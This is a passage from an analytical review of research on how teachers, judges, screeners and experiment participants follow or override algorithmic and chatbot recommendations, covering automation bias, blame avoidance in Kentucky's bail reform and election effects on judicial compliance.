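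A teacher who kept the 5 would miss the fair grade by three points. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers missed the fair grade by an average of about 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an algorithm, an error about 14% larger. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the algorithm label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%.

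When the proposed grade was too lenient, teachers' grades were off by about 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the algorithm label, a difference well within chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.63 to 0.41, is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades from these cases alone. The claim that the label matters more for harsh grades depends on a combined analysis, in which the two effects differed significantly.

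The errors under both labels are more surprising than the difference between the labels. Teachers only had to count the right answers on the checklist, yet on average their grades were still off by about half of the original three-point error or more. Some of this may be deliberate, since some teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a hard home life when they grade. Such a teacher might give a weak student more than 2 without deferring to the recommendation. But leniency cannot explain why teachers still graded too low when the recommendation was too harsh.

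Teachers deferred to the algorithm even though they were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5). The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that the algorithm was competent. The evidence for this is mixed, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and on average teachers rated human graders as more able than the algorithm.

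### Answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people on how a language model's answers affect reasoning. The experiments used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

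According to a summary by the firm Winsome Marketing, participants' accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was right and fell 15 points below it when the AI was made to give wrong answers. The 15-point drop understates how often people adopted the wrong answers, because it leaves out those who adopted one but would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave added time pressure in one experiment and incentives in another. They report that these changes affected overall performance, but faulty AI answers still reduced accuracy. The effect was strongest among people who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

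Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* explains that they distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator to assist one's own reasoning. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, describes their larger claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

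The accuracy figures show that wrong answers mislead people, but they are weaker evidence that people surrender their judgment to the AI. Someone who thinks about the AI's answer and finds it convincing will make the same mistake as someone who copies it. Slowing reviewers down might help those who copy, but would do little for those persuaded by a plausible argument. Puzzles are also a poor stand-in for bail decisions or diagnosis, where the reviewer usually knows things that the system does not.

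### Miscalculated and arbitrary scores in real decisions

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study wrong advice in real decisions. When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, with the help of an algorithm's risk score. For a time, some of the scores on the screen were miscalculations. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

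The screeners were experienced workers making decisions about real families, and they clearly did not follow the tool blindly, but they may not have detected its errors. A screener who ignored the score and judged each call on its merits would also agree more often with correct scores than with wrong ones. This is the same kind of coincidence that makes raw compliance rates misleading. In either case, the screeners' own judgment limited the damage. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

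Lee and colleagues studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2021–22. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw, so the same applicant might appear as a 6 or an 8 by chance. Showing the higher score did not meaningfully increase the chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

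This is reassuring about arbitrary scores, but it doesn't show that admissions officers catch errors, since there is no objectively correct admissions decision. The experiment also doesn't test how people respond to a displayed warning of uncertainty, because officers saw a single score and no sign that another model disagreed. The university offered the score mainly to help officers decide which applications to read early or more closely. It only predicted how their office usually decides, so it may have added little to the essays, reference letters and academic records they already had. Because every application came with a score, the experiment cannot show whether having one at all changed decisions.

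### Accurate scores and the weight given to risk

Even an accurate prediction can distort a decision. A judge must estimate a defendant's risk and also decide how much risk justifies jail. Supporters of risk tools generally assume that a score improves the estimate without affecting the second judgment. Green and Chen (2021) tested this assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They recruited 2,140 lay participants online to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans for home improvements.

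The study compared decisions made with and without a score at the same level of perceived risk. In the loan decisions, people who had seen a score were less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. The score therefore affected more than their estimates of risk. If two people both thought an applicant had a 30% chance of default, the one who had seen a score was less likely to approve the loan. In the bail decisions, participants with a score reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but these shifts counteracted the potential benefit.

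Counting wrong predictions would not detect this problem, which can occur even when every prediction is right. Comparing decisions made with and without a score is not enough either. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one, but the experiment could not determine whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or the importance they gave to risk.

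Green and Chen's participants were not officials, and professional training may make people's views about risk more stable. Green and Chen reply that judges share many of the biases found in lay people. The Dane County trial offers a partial check. The printout left the total number of signature bonds unchanged, so it did not make judges more cautious overall. Judges did give fewer signature bonds to people with high scores, which could be because they had learned something about those people or because they had begun to give risk more weight.

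### Why officials override and experimental subjects defer

Bail judges in the sample of Angelova and colleagues rejected two-thirds of recommendations to detain. In experiments, by contrast, wrong advice regularly pulls people away from correct answers:

| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | Effect of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half the images | 7% of all assisted estimates changed from right to wrong |
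| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and final-year students | 10% of cases at first, 100% at the end | 42% of wrong advice accepted in the last block |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Always | Grades missed by 1.4–1.9 points; keeping the wrong grade would miss by 3 |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people solving puzzles | On selected questions | Accuracy 15 points below baseline |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The judges' figure covers all recommendations to detain, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong, while the experimental figures concern wrong advice or the harm it did. A reviewer can override a tool often and still accept most of its errors. The pathology experts switched to the program's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 estimates, but more than half of those switches were mistakes.

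However, officials probably resist advice more than experimental subjects do, most likely because they have more information. Participants in the heart-sound trial had little more than the recording and a few facts about the patient. A judge has the police account and the lawyers' arguments as well as the score, and so has grounds for disagreeing with it. Still, having more information does not guarantee that people will correct a wrong recommendation. The Greek teachers had a checklist that gave them the right answer, and many did not fully use it.

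Higher stakes should also make people more careful, and participants in online experiments face no serious penalty for mistakes. Shaw and Nave's incentives raised accuracy but did not remove the harm from faulty answers. Even physical danger may not make people careful enough. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (2026). However, they might reasonably have expected the carmaker to keep them safe.

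Officials also use the same tool for years, whereas each teacher saw a single grade and the heart-sound trial lasted 40 recordings. Repeated use can teach people where a tool tends to go wrong, if they find out what happened in earlier cases. It can also make them rely more on a tool that usually works.

Finally, an official may have to take the blame for a bad decision, which participants in an experiment do not. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the person in an automated system a "moral crumple zone" because that person absorbs the blame when the system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The prospect of blame gives officials a reason to check advice before accepting it, but it can also make following the advice safer for them. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice has no excuse if that person commits a crime.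 Still, judges override recommendations to detain often enough to show that they care about more than avoiding blame.

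## Why people follow or override: information, blame and routine

Advice can change a decision by giving the reviewer new information. A judge who thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court sees a low risk score, lowers that estimate and releases the person. Advice can also reduce the blame a reviewer faces for a mistake if the tool recommended the decision. A judge may then release someone without having changed the estimate. The way to change how often reviewers comply depends on why they comply. Judges who want information should respond to a more accurate tool, while judges who want to avoid blame will care more about whether the public accepts the tool as an excuse.

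People often follow advice even when they don't need it to protect themselves from blame. The Greek teachers moved towards a wrong grade although nobody would have blamed them for giving the right one. Officials face more blame than experimental subjects do, so the wish to avoid it might influence them in addition to whatever they learn from the tool.

### A simple model of blame

Albright compares the two accounts using a model in which a judge weighs the cost of releasing a defendant against the cost of being strict. In simplified form, the judge releases the defendant when

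p × m < d

Let p be the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released, m be how bad such a visible mistake is for the judge, and d be how bad detention is for the judge. The judge releases the defendant when p × m is less than d, which means when p is below d ÷ m.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that d is 1 and m is 4. The judge then releases people with a risk below 25%. If the tool recommends release, the judge can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong, so m might fall to 2.5. The judge now releases people with a risk below 40%. With these invented numbers, the recommendation changes the decision for a defendant at 30% but not for one at 20% or 45%:

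| Risk (p) | Cost of release without a recommendation (m = 4) | Cost of release when the tool recommends it (m = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80: judge releases | 0.50: judge releases |
| 30% | 1.20: judge detains | 0.75: judge releases |
| 45% | 1.80: judge detains | 1.13: judge detains |

Information changes p instead. If a score lowered the judge's estimate for the second defendant from 30% to 20%, the judge would release that person even if m stayed at 4.

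A recommendation to detain gives a judge little protection from blame, because nobody can observe that a detained person would have behaved well. However, it can expose the judge to more blame for releasing someone. If overriding the tool raised m from 4 to 5, the judge would release only people with a risk below 20%. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

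Albright's full model is about money bail, which some defendants can pay, so what a judge loses by being strict also depends on how likely the defendant is to stay in jail. She assumes that judges care only about their reputation. (She calls this liability, but she means public blame, not lawsuits.) In her model, a crime by someone who paid money bail does not hurt the judge's reputation, because the strict decision looks right in hindsight. Real judges presumably care about victims too, and a recommendation cannot remove that part of m. If concern for victims made up 2 of the 4 units in the example, a recommendation could not raise the threshold above 50%, however much blame it removed.

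### Kentucky's law of June 2011

Kentucky provides a test of the cover account because its judges had predictions before they had recommendations. The state's judges usually set bail over the phone. Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviewed them, added up the points on the checklist and called a judge. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. The officer described the alleged incident and could mention the risk level (low, moderate or high) but not the number of points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

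The new law, House Bill 463, took effect on June 8, 2011, after the state's incarcerated population had grown for a decade. From then on, the officer had to report the risk level and, if it was low or moderate, the recommendation against money bail. A judge who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, but Albright notes that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

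The statute is worded more strongly than "recommendation" suggests. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, a court "shall order" a low-risk defendant's release without money bail. It also "shall release" a moderate-risk defendant without money bail, but must consider extra conditions such as drug testing or an electronic tag. These duties depended on the court's own view of the defendant's risk, so a judge who disagreed with the tool could find a higher risk. The section did not mention the risk tool in 2011, although Preston (2011), in *Pretrial Release and HB463*, told Kentucky's public defenders that courts now had to use it. A later version of the statutes explicitly requires the court to consider the risk assessment.

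### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013. Pretrial officers calculated the risk level the same way throughout that period. This is a big advantage over the immigration case, where the agency changed its scores and its recommendations on the same day.

If a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction, the law should have had no effect, because judges already knew the risk level on which the recommendation was based. If a recommendation also protects judges from blame, they should have waived money bail more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants and about as often as before for high-risk ones.

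The results fit the second prediction. The 15-point rise in release without money bail, an increase of about 50%, occurred only among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The rate rose by an estimated 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. At a score of 0, judges had already waived money bail in 60% of cases, and the rate rose by 14.8 points. At 13, it rose by 10.1 points from a base of 18%, a smaller change in points but a much larger one in proportion.

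The 50% figure is the effect of the whole policy, including any effect on judges who first heard the risk level when the law made it compulsory. Albright estimated that judges had been using the level in about 80% of cases before then. She used that estimate to work out how much of the change at the line between moderate and high risk came from the recommendation.

Three things differ between a defendant who scores 13 and one who scores 14. Let R be the effect of the recommendation on lenient bail, L the effect of a moderate label instead of a high one, and F the effect of having fewer prior felony convictions. In percentage points, the gaps between the two scores were:

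- after the law: R + L + F = 12.7
- before the law, with judges using the label in 80% of cases: 0.8L + F = 6.5

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves R + 0.2L = 6.2. If the label had no effect, the recommendation's effect, R, is the full 6.2 percentage points. If the felony convictions had no effect, the label's effect, L, is at its largest, 8.1 points, and R is 4.6. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants who scored 14, so an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points is a relative increase of roughly 30–40%.

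That range accounts for uncertainty about how much the label mattered, but not for sampling error, which is considerable because so few cases predate the law. It also assumes that judges who had ignored the label would respond to it like those who had used it. Albright's estimate for these marginal cases has fallen as she has revised the paper, from 50% in the March 2024 draft to 40% in the November version and then to 30–40%.

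Albright's other check avoids most of this arithmetic. She looked at the 7% of cases in which people faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of 0, meaning no pending case, no convictions, no missed court dates and no other risk factor. A judge could quickly see that such a person was low risk, and so should have learned almost nothing from the official label. Yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%. This is the best evidence in the study that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction.

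### Obedience and other explanations

Evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own does not show that the effect comes from cover. In the model, the decision depends only on the ratio of d to m. The threshold rises from 25% to 40% if m falls from 4 to 2.5, or if m stays at 4 and d rises from 1 to 1.6. Anything that made judges more reluctant to demand money from lower-risk defendants would therefore produce the same pattern in the data.

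Some judges may have waived money bail because they believed in following the law, regardless of what newspapers might print, and this could have had the same effect. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. She treats this as evidence that the law gave judges cover from blame, but judges who were simply obeying the law would say the same thing.

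Kentucky's judges still required money bail or detention in more than half of the cases the law covered, so they did not treat it as a strict order. Preston had warned that some courts would bend the law to fit their existing practice, and had urged defence lawyers to appeal often. But partial obedience could still explain a rise of 15 points, if some judges felt bound by the law and others found ways around it.

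Judges could also have followed recommendations out of convenience. An override took only a few words, but a judge with no strong view of the case and only minutes to decide might have accepted the recommendation to avoid giving a reason. This would slightly discourage judges from being strict, much as obedience does.

The recommendation may have carried information that Albright's test misses. The label "moderate" places a defendant between low and high risk without giving a probability. A judge who took it to mean a 30% chance of misconduct might have lowered that estimate on seeing the recommendation, since legislators would be unlikely to recommend releasing dangerous people. This explanation works less well for people with no risk factors, because judges had already waived money bail for two-thirds of them and had little reason to think they were dangerous.

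Other parts of the law took effect on the same day. According to Preston, they capped bail for most misdemeanours that involved no injury or sexual contact, gave defendants a $100 credit towards bail for each day in jail, and directed courts to release without money bail many people charged with certain drug offences. These provisions had exceptions for defendants the court considered a flight risk or a danger to others, so they mainly helped the same people who gained a recommendation. Albright removed cases affected by the new rules on police citations, but she does not discuss these other provisions.

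The drug provision would probably have increased release without money bail, while the caps and credits could have increased or reduced it. Once the law limited the amount, judges who had been using high bail to keep people in jail had less reason to demand money, but judges who disliked jailing people for being poor could feel more comfortable setting a small bail. The cap matters most for Albright's check on people with no risk factors, because all of them faced misdemeanour charges.

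The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial rise had disappeared by early 2016. Cover from blame and obedience also don't easily explain this decline, because judges could still have pointed to the statute.

Evidence from sentencing guidelines, an older kind of recommendation, supports Albright's basic finding. She cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between cases. The errors reflected nothing about the defendant, so the recommended figure itself must have influenced judges. They may have wanted protection from blame, or they may have believed the figure was right.

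To tell whether judges follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame, researchers would need to compare judges who face different amounts of blame for the same mistake. A judge about to face voters should value an excuse more than one who has just won a long term, but both have the same duty to obey the statute. Albright did not make this comparison.

If cover explains part of the rise, its strength probably depends on who makes the recommendation. Kentucky's checklist was simple, but elected legislators had written the policy attached to it, and they could plausibly take the blame. Albright told McKay that lawmakers, rather than the judge, may now bear part of the criticism when a lenient decision goes wrong. A company that sells an AI system may be less willing to accept blame. According to Albright, when researchers found racial bias in a health-care algorithm, its developer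 said that the recommendation was only one of many pieces of information doctors were meant to use. A doctor who followed such a system and made a mistake could expect little help from its maker. A hospital that ordered its doctors to follow the system would give them more cover, even if the system was no more accurate.

### How judges in four courts use scores

Interviews can show what judges think they are doing when they follow a tool, which statistics on their decisions cannot. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban US courts between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there, a high share for a group that rarely agrees to interviews. Esthappan also interviewed pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. All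 four courts used conventional statistical tools rather than machine learning.

Judges described a fear of blame much like the one in Albright's model. In one county they spoke of a newspaper rule: avoid any decision that might put them in the next day's paper. They worried about releasing someone who went on to hurt another person, but described no comparable pressure over people they had detained unnecessarily. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted using the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall could tell the victim that the law and the score guided his decision.

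Judges could use the score in this way without relying on it consistently. In the hearings Esthappan watched, they usually began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they disagreed with a score, they said they were ruling "despite" it and briefly gave a reason of their own. One judge, Garcia, said she would reject a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man despite his low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not take into account.

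Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are stronger evidence that judges cite scores selectively than that they do so to justify punitive decisions. Hall used the score to defend a decision more lenient than the victim wanted, and Garcia overrode scores in both directions. But if judges expect criticism only for leniency, as Esthappan found, they can ignore a low score and detain someone with little political risk, while they could be blamed for ignoring a high score and releasing someone. Scores would then make judges harsher on balance, even if the tool recommended release as often as detention.

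Blame was only part of the explanation, because some judges also used the score as information. Hearings most often lasted about five minutes, and judges sometimes received the file as the clerk called the case. One judge, Brown, said he normally looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it, but turned straight to the number when he had to rush into court unprepared. Another, Williams, found very high and very low scores useful but learned little from those in the middle.

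Selective citation makes it harder to tell how much a tool matters, because a judge can credit the score for a decision they had already made. In Hall's example, he may have been willing to release the defendant whatever the score was, or he may have felt able to only because the score gave him a reason he could offer the victim. Interviews cannot settle which is true, because judges may not know and have reason to present their decisions as independent.

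Esthappan also cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually made the recommended decision without usually agreeing with the score. Some may have wanted protection from blame or lacked the time to disagree, and others may have reached the same decision for their own reasons.

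How judges respond to a score also depends on who prepared it. According to earlier research that Esthappan reviews, court staff sometimes adjust the information they enter until the tool produces a result they consider right. A judge who accepts such a score is partly following a colleague's opinion. In Esthappan's own study, judges were most sceptical of the scores in the southern county, where they hardly knew the pretrial officers who calculated them.

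## What elections and public attention do to compliance

If judges follow a tool partly to avoid blame, they should follow it more closely when an election is near and bad publicity could lose them their job. The study by Angelova and colleagues offers a test, since it compares bail judges who were about to face voters with judges who were not. Its results are hard to interpret because American judges tended to become harsher before elections even without an algorithm.

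### Bail decisions around the 2017 election

Of the 55 judges in the sample, 17 faced re-election in 2017. Angelova and colleagues compared their release decisions with those of the other 38 judges in each of the four quarters before the general election and the four after, then looked at how the gap between the groups changed. Like the Kentucky comparison of defendants before and after the 2011 law, this method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally. It would mislead only if something besides the election changed for those 17 judges alone.

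The two groups heard very similar cases. In both groups, the tool recommended detention for 20% of defendants, 43% of defendants faced a felony charge, and the average defendant had about 9.8 prior arrests, according to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues.

Angelova and colleagues write in their abstract that judges up for re-election are "much more likely" to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but they don't quantify the increase there. Release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

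A court that looked only at averages for the whole period would miss this change. From November 2016 to July 2019, both groups overrode the tool in 23% of cases. The judges who faced voters released 68% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining, and the others released 67%.

Even in the last quarter before the vote, the overall compliance rate would be a poor guide to how judges treat defendants whom the tool recommends detaining. For example, if judges released those defendants 10 percentage points less often, overall compliance would rise by only 2 points, from 77% to 79%, because those defendants make up a fifth of all cases.

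### Why the misconduct result says little

Angelova and colleagues also found little change in pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). They conclude that more public scrutiny, at least in the form of competitive partisan elections, will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

The misconduct result is weak support for that conclusion. A 10-point fall in release among the 20% of defendants whom the tool recommended detaining would put 2% more of all defendants in jail. If 30% of those extra detainees would have missed court or committed a crime, the misconduct rate among all defendants would fall by

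0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.

Only the 20% comes from the study. The other two inputs are illustrative, but the result would be small with any plausible values.

The expected change would also be hard to detect. The 17 judges heard 9,513 cases in 33 months, or about 865 a quarter. If a fifth of all defendants normally commit some kind of misconduct (another assumed figure), the rate for one quarter has a standard error of about 1.4 points, more than twice the expected change. Comparing that quarter with other quarters and other judges adds uncertainty. Even if every extra detainee would have offended, misconduct would have fallen by only 2 points, which could still be due to chance. The data therefore can't show whether the judges chose the extra detainees well.

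Even a clear fall in misconduct would not have shown that judges were using the tool more effectively. With the illustrative figures, they would have jailed seven people who would not have offended for every three who would have. Whether that is more effective depends on how much harm detention does, which a misconduct rate does not measure.

The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote, which is a better reason to doubt that elections improve the use of risk tools. Even if their decisions did improve beforehand, the improvement didn't last.

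### Trust in the tool or fear of releasing people

A judge who starts following more detention recommendations may trust the tool more, or may have become less willing to release anyone. Defendants whom the tool recommends releasing can help separate these explanations. Judges normally detained 12% of these defendants, so if judges had come to trust the tool more, they should have released more of them before the election. If judges had become harsher towards everybody, they should have released fewer. If judges wanted to be harsher but needed a detention recommendation as an excuse, the release rate for this group should have changed little.

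The abstract mentions an increase in compliance only for advice to detain, which is some evidence against a general rise in trust. Over the whole period, the judges who faced voters released 89% of the people the tool recommended releasing, compared with 88% for the other judges. These averages suggest that the two groups followed release advice at similar rates, but a change that lasted only one quarter would hardly affect them.

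The timing is stronger evidence against trust as the explanation. A judge who has learned that a tool is reliable has no reason to stop believing it after an election. An election also doesn't change what judges know about a defendant. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of a companion study by the same researchers, explains that bail judges also had information that the tool did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. Judges who released high-risk defendants because of such information in the spring could do the same in the autumn.

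It is harder to tell whether the tool gave judges cover or whether they would have become harsher without it. In the model described earlier, an election makes a visible mistake more damaging to judges, so they accept less risk. This mostly affects high-risk defendants, because low-risk ones remain safe to release. Judges might therefore detain more of the same people even without the tool, and when the tool is present, this harshness would look like greater compliance.

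A better test would compare defendants just above and just below the tool's cut-off, who have almost the same risk but get opposite recommendations. If judges use the recommendation to protect themselves from blame, the gap in release rates between the two groups should widen before an election. If judges are simply becoming harsher, release rates should fall by about the same amount in both groups.

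### Harsher sentences before elections

Judges with no risk score to cite have given longer sentences as their next election approached. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, found this pattern in 22,095 Pennsylvania sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to the effect, an average of four to seven weeks per sentence.

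Pennsylvania was an unlikely place to find such an effect. Its sitting judges face voters only once every ten years, in an unopposed yes-or-no vote on whether they should stay. Huber and Gordon argue that judges worry anyway because voters know so little about them. One publicized case can decide a voter's opinion, and the publicized cases are nearly always ones where the judge seems too lenient. Victims' groups, police officers and ambitious legislators have reasons to draw attention to a released offender who commits another crime. People who think their own sentence was too long get less attention, because almost every convict says so. The bail judges who told Esthappan that they tried to stay out of the next day's newspaper had the same concern.

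How harsh a sentence the public wants may depend on how people learn about the case. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment by Roberts and Edwards in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer thought the sentence too lenient after reading a detailed account of the court proceedings. Scrutiny by people who had seen the evidence might therefore push judges in a different direction from scrutiny by people who had only read the news.

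*Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges face election every four years and anyone qualified may run against them. Its main analysis covers 18,447 convictions for murder, rape, robbery and assault between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, or roughly half a year on an average sentence of 67 months.

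Several comparisons make explanations other than the election unlikely. Judges about to retire did not become harsher at the end of their last term. Sentences did not follow the election cycle for less serious crimes, which newspapers seldom cover, or in neighbouring Oregon, which elects its judges on a different schedule.

Washington also had sentencing guidelines, which set a recommended range for each case based on the crime and the offender's record. Judges normally exceeded the range in about 6% of these serious cases, and they did so 50% more often at the end of the election cycle than at the beginning. They therefore complied less as the election approached, even though a sentence above the range required special findings and could be appealed. Bail judges, by contrast, followed harsh advice more often before elections. The comparison is imperfect because a guideline is not a prediction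 about an individual, but elections seem to make judges harsher, which raises compliance with harsh recommendations and lowers compliance with those that limit severity.

Elections may not push all judges in the same direction. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, argue that as an election nears, judges who care about their reputation become milder if they are known as strict and harsher if they are known as lenient. They find support for this in sentencing data from Pennsylvania, the state that Huber and Gordon also studied. If they are right, an election could make lenient judges accept more advice to detain and strict judges accept more advice to release. These changes would partly cancel out in an average across all judges. The bail study included only 17 judges up for re-election, so it provides little evidence about such differences.

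### Courts where elections make no difference

Electoral cycles in sentencing are less common than these studies suggest. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, applied the same method to data from ten states. They confirmed the cycles that earlier studies had found in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. In Georgia, Kentucky and Minnesota, their estimates were precise enough to rule out a cycle. The results for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were too uncertain to show whether a cycle existed. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints and reappoints judges, sentences became slightly milder before reappointment, but the difference could be due to chance.

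Dippel and Poyker's best explanation is electoral competition, since judges became harsher in states where candidates attracted more donors and more often faced a challenger. An average race drew 30 donors in Washington and 34 in North Carolina, but only 6 in Kentucky. The explanation fits imperfectly, because a third of Kentucky's races were contested, about the same share as in Washington. Ten states are also too few to separate the effect of competition from other differences between them.

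If competition does drive the effect, it was probably near its strongest in the bail study, whose judges ran in competitive elections under party labels. Compliance might not change at all in courts where judges rarely face an opponent. The date of the evidence may matter too. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) examines American district attorneys, the elected officials who run local prosecutions. It estimates that an election year raised prison admissions by as much as replacing a typical district attorney with one harsher than 80% of those in the state. The effect was larger in contested races, and it shrank between 1986 and 2006 as public opinion about punishment softened. Sentencing studies that use data from the 1990s may therefore exaggerate the pressure on judges today, although the bail judges were still responding to an election in 2017.

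### How judges get their jobs

Judges may still think about keeping their jobs between elections. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) raised this possibility in *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society policy brief on why risk tools did so little to reduce incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia. Judges in both states serve eight-year terms, after which Kentucky's run in nonpartisan elections and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment.

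In Kentucky, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose 4 points after the 2011 law, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright found a larger rise, 15 points, in release without money bail, but that figure includes some people who would otherwise have paid bail and been released.

Virginia introduced its tool statewide in 2002 to identify the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders and divert them from prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted fell from 34% to 33%.

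Stevenson and Doleac contrast these states with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and both governors of the period strongly supported reform. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges appointed by a reformer have less reason to fear looking soft on crime. The American Constitution Society, which published the brief, treats the findings as a reason to take politics out of selecting judges.

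The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. It covers only three states, and New Jersey changed its whole bail system, not just the advice its judges received. The tools in Kentucky and New Jersey advised on bail, while Virginia's advised on sentencing. According to Stevenson and Doleac, New Jersey's judges cooperated partly because the politicians who appointed them wanted reform, so that state's experience doesn't support taking politics out of judicial selection.

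Differences within each state are a more serious problem, because the way a state chooses its judges cannot explain gaps between judges chosen in the same way. In Kentucky, some judges waived money bail for more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants and others for almost none, with a median of 37%. In Virginia, the strictest judges diverted about 20% of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion, and the most lenient almost 70%. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a judge's area, age and previous occupation all help to predict compliance, but the observed factors leave half of the variation between judges unexplained.

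Dippel and Poyker found that sentences did not become clearly harsher in either Kentucky or Virginia as the end of a judge's term approached, so their results also don't support the idea that judges there fear for their jobs. This does not refute Stevenson and Doleac, because a judge who always worries about voters would be equally strict every year, and a study of electoral cycles would miss the effect. Dippel and Poyker also looked only at sentences for serious violent crimes, while the two tools mostly concerned bail and nonviolent offences.

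Stevenson and Doleac add that a risk tool could in theory counter political pressure by protecting judges from blame for lenient decisions they already wanted to make. Albright's findings in Kentucky fit that idea. The bail study suggests that such a tool can also make harsh decisions easier to defend, and judges may prefer harsh decisions just before an election.

### Umpires whose calls a machine can overrule

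Mistakes are easier to count in tennis than in bail hearings, because a ball lands either in or out and cameras record where. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overrule officials. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed.

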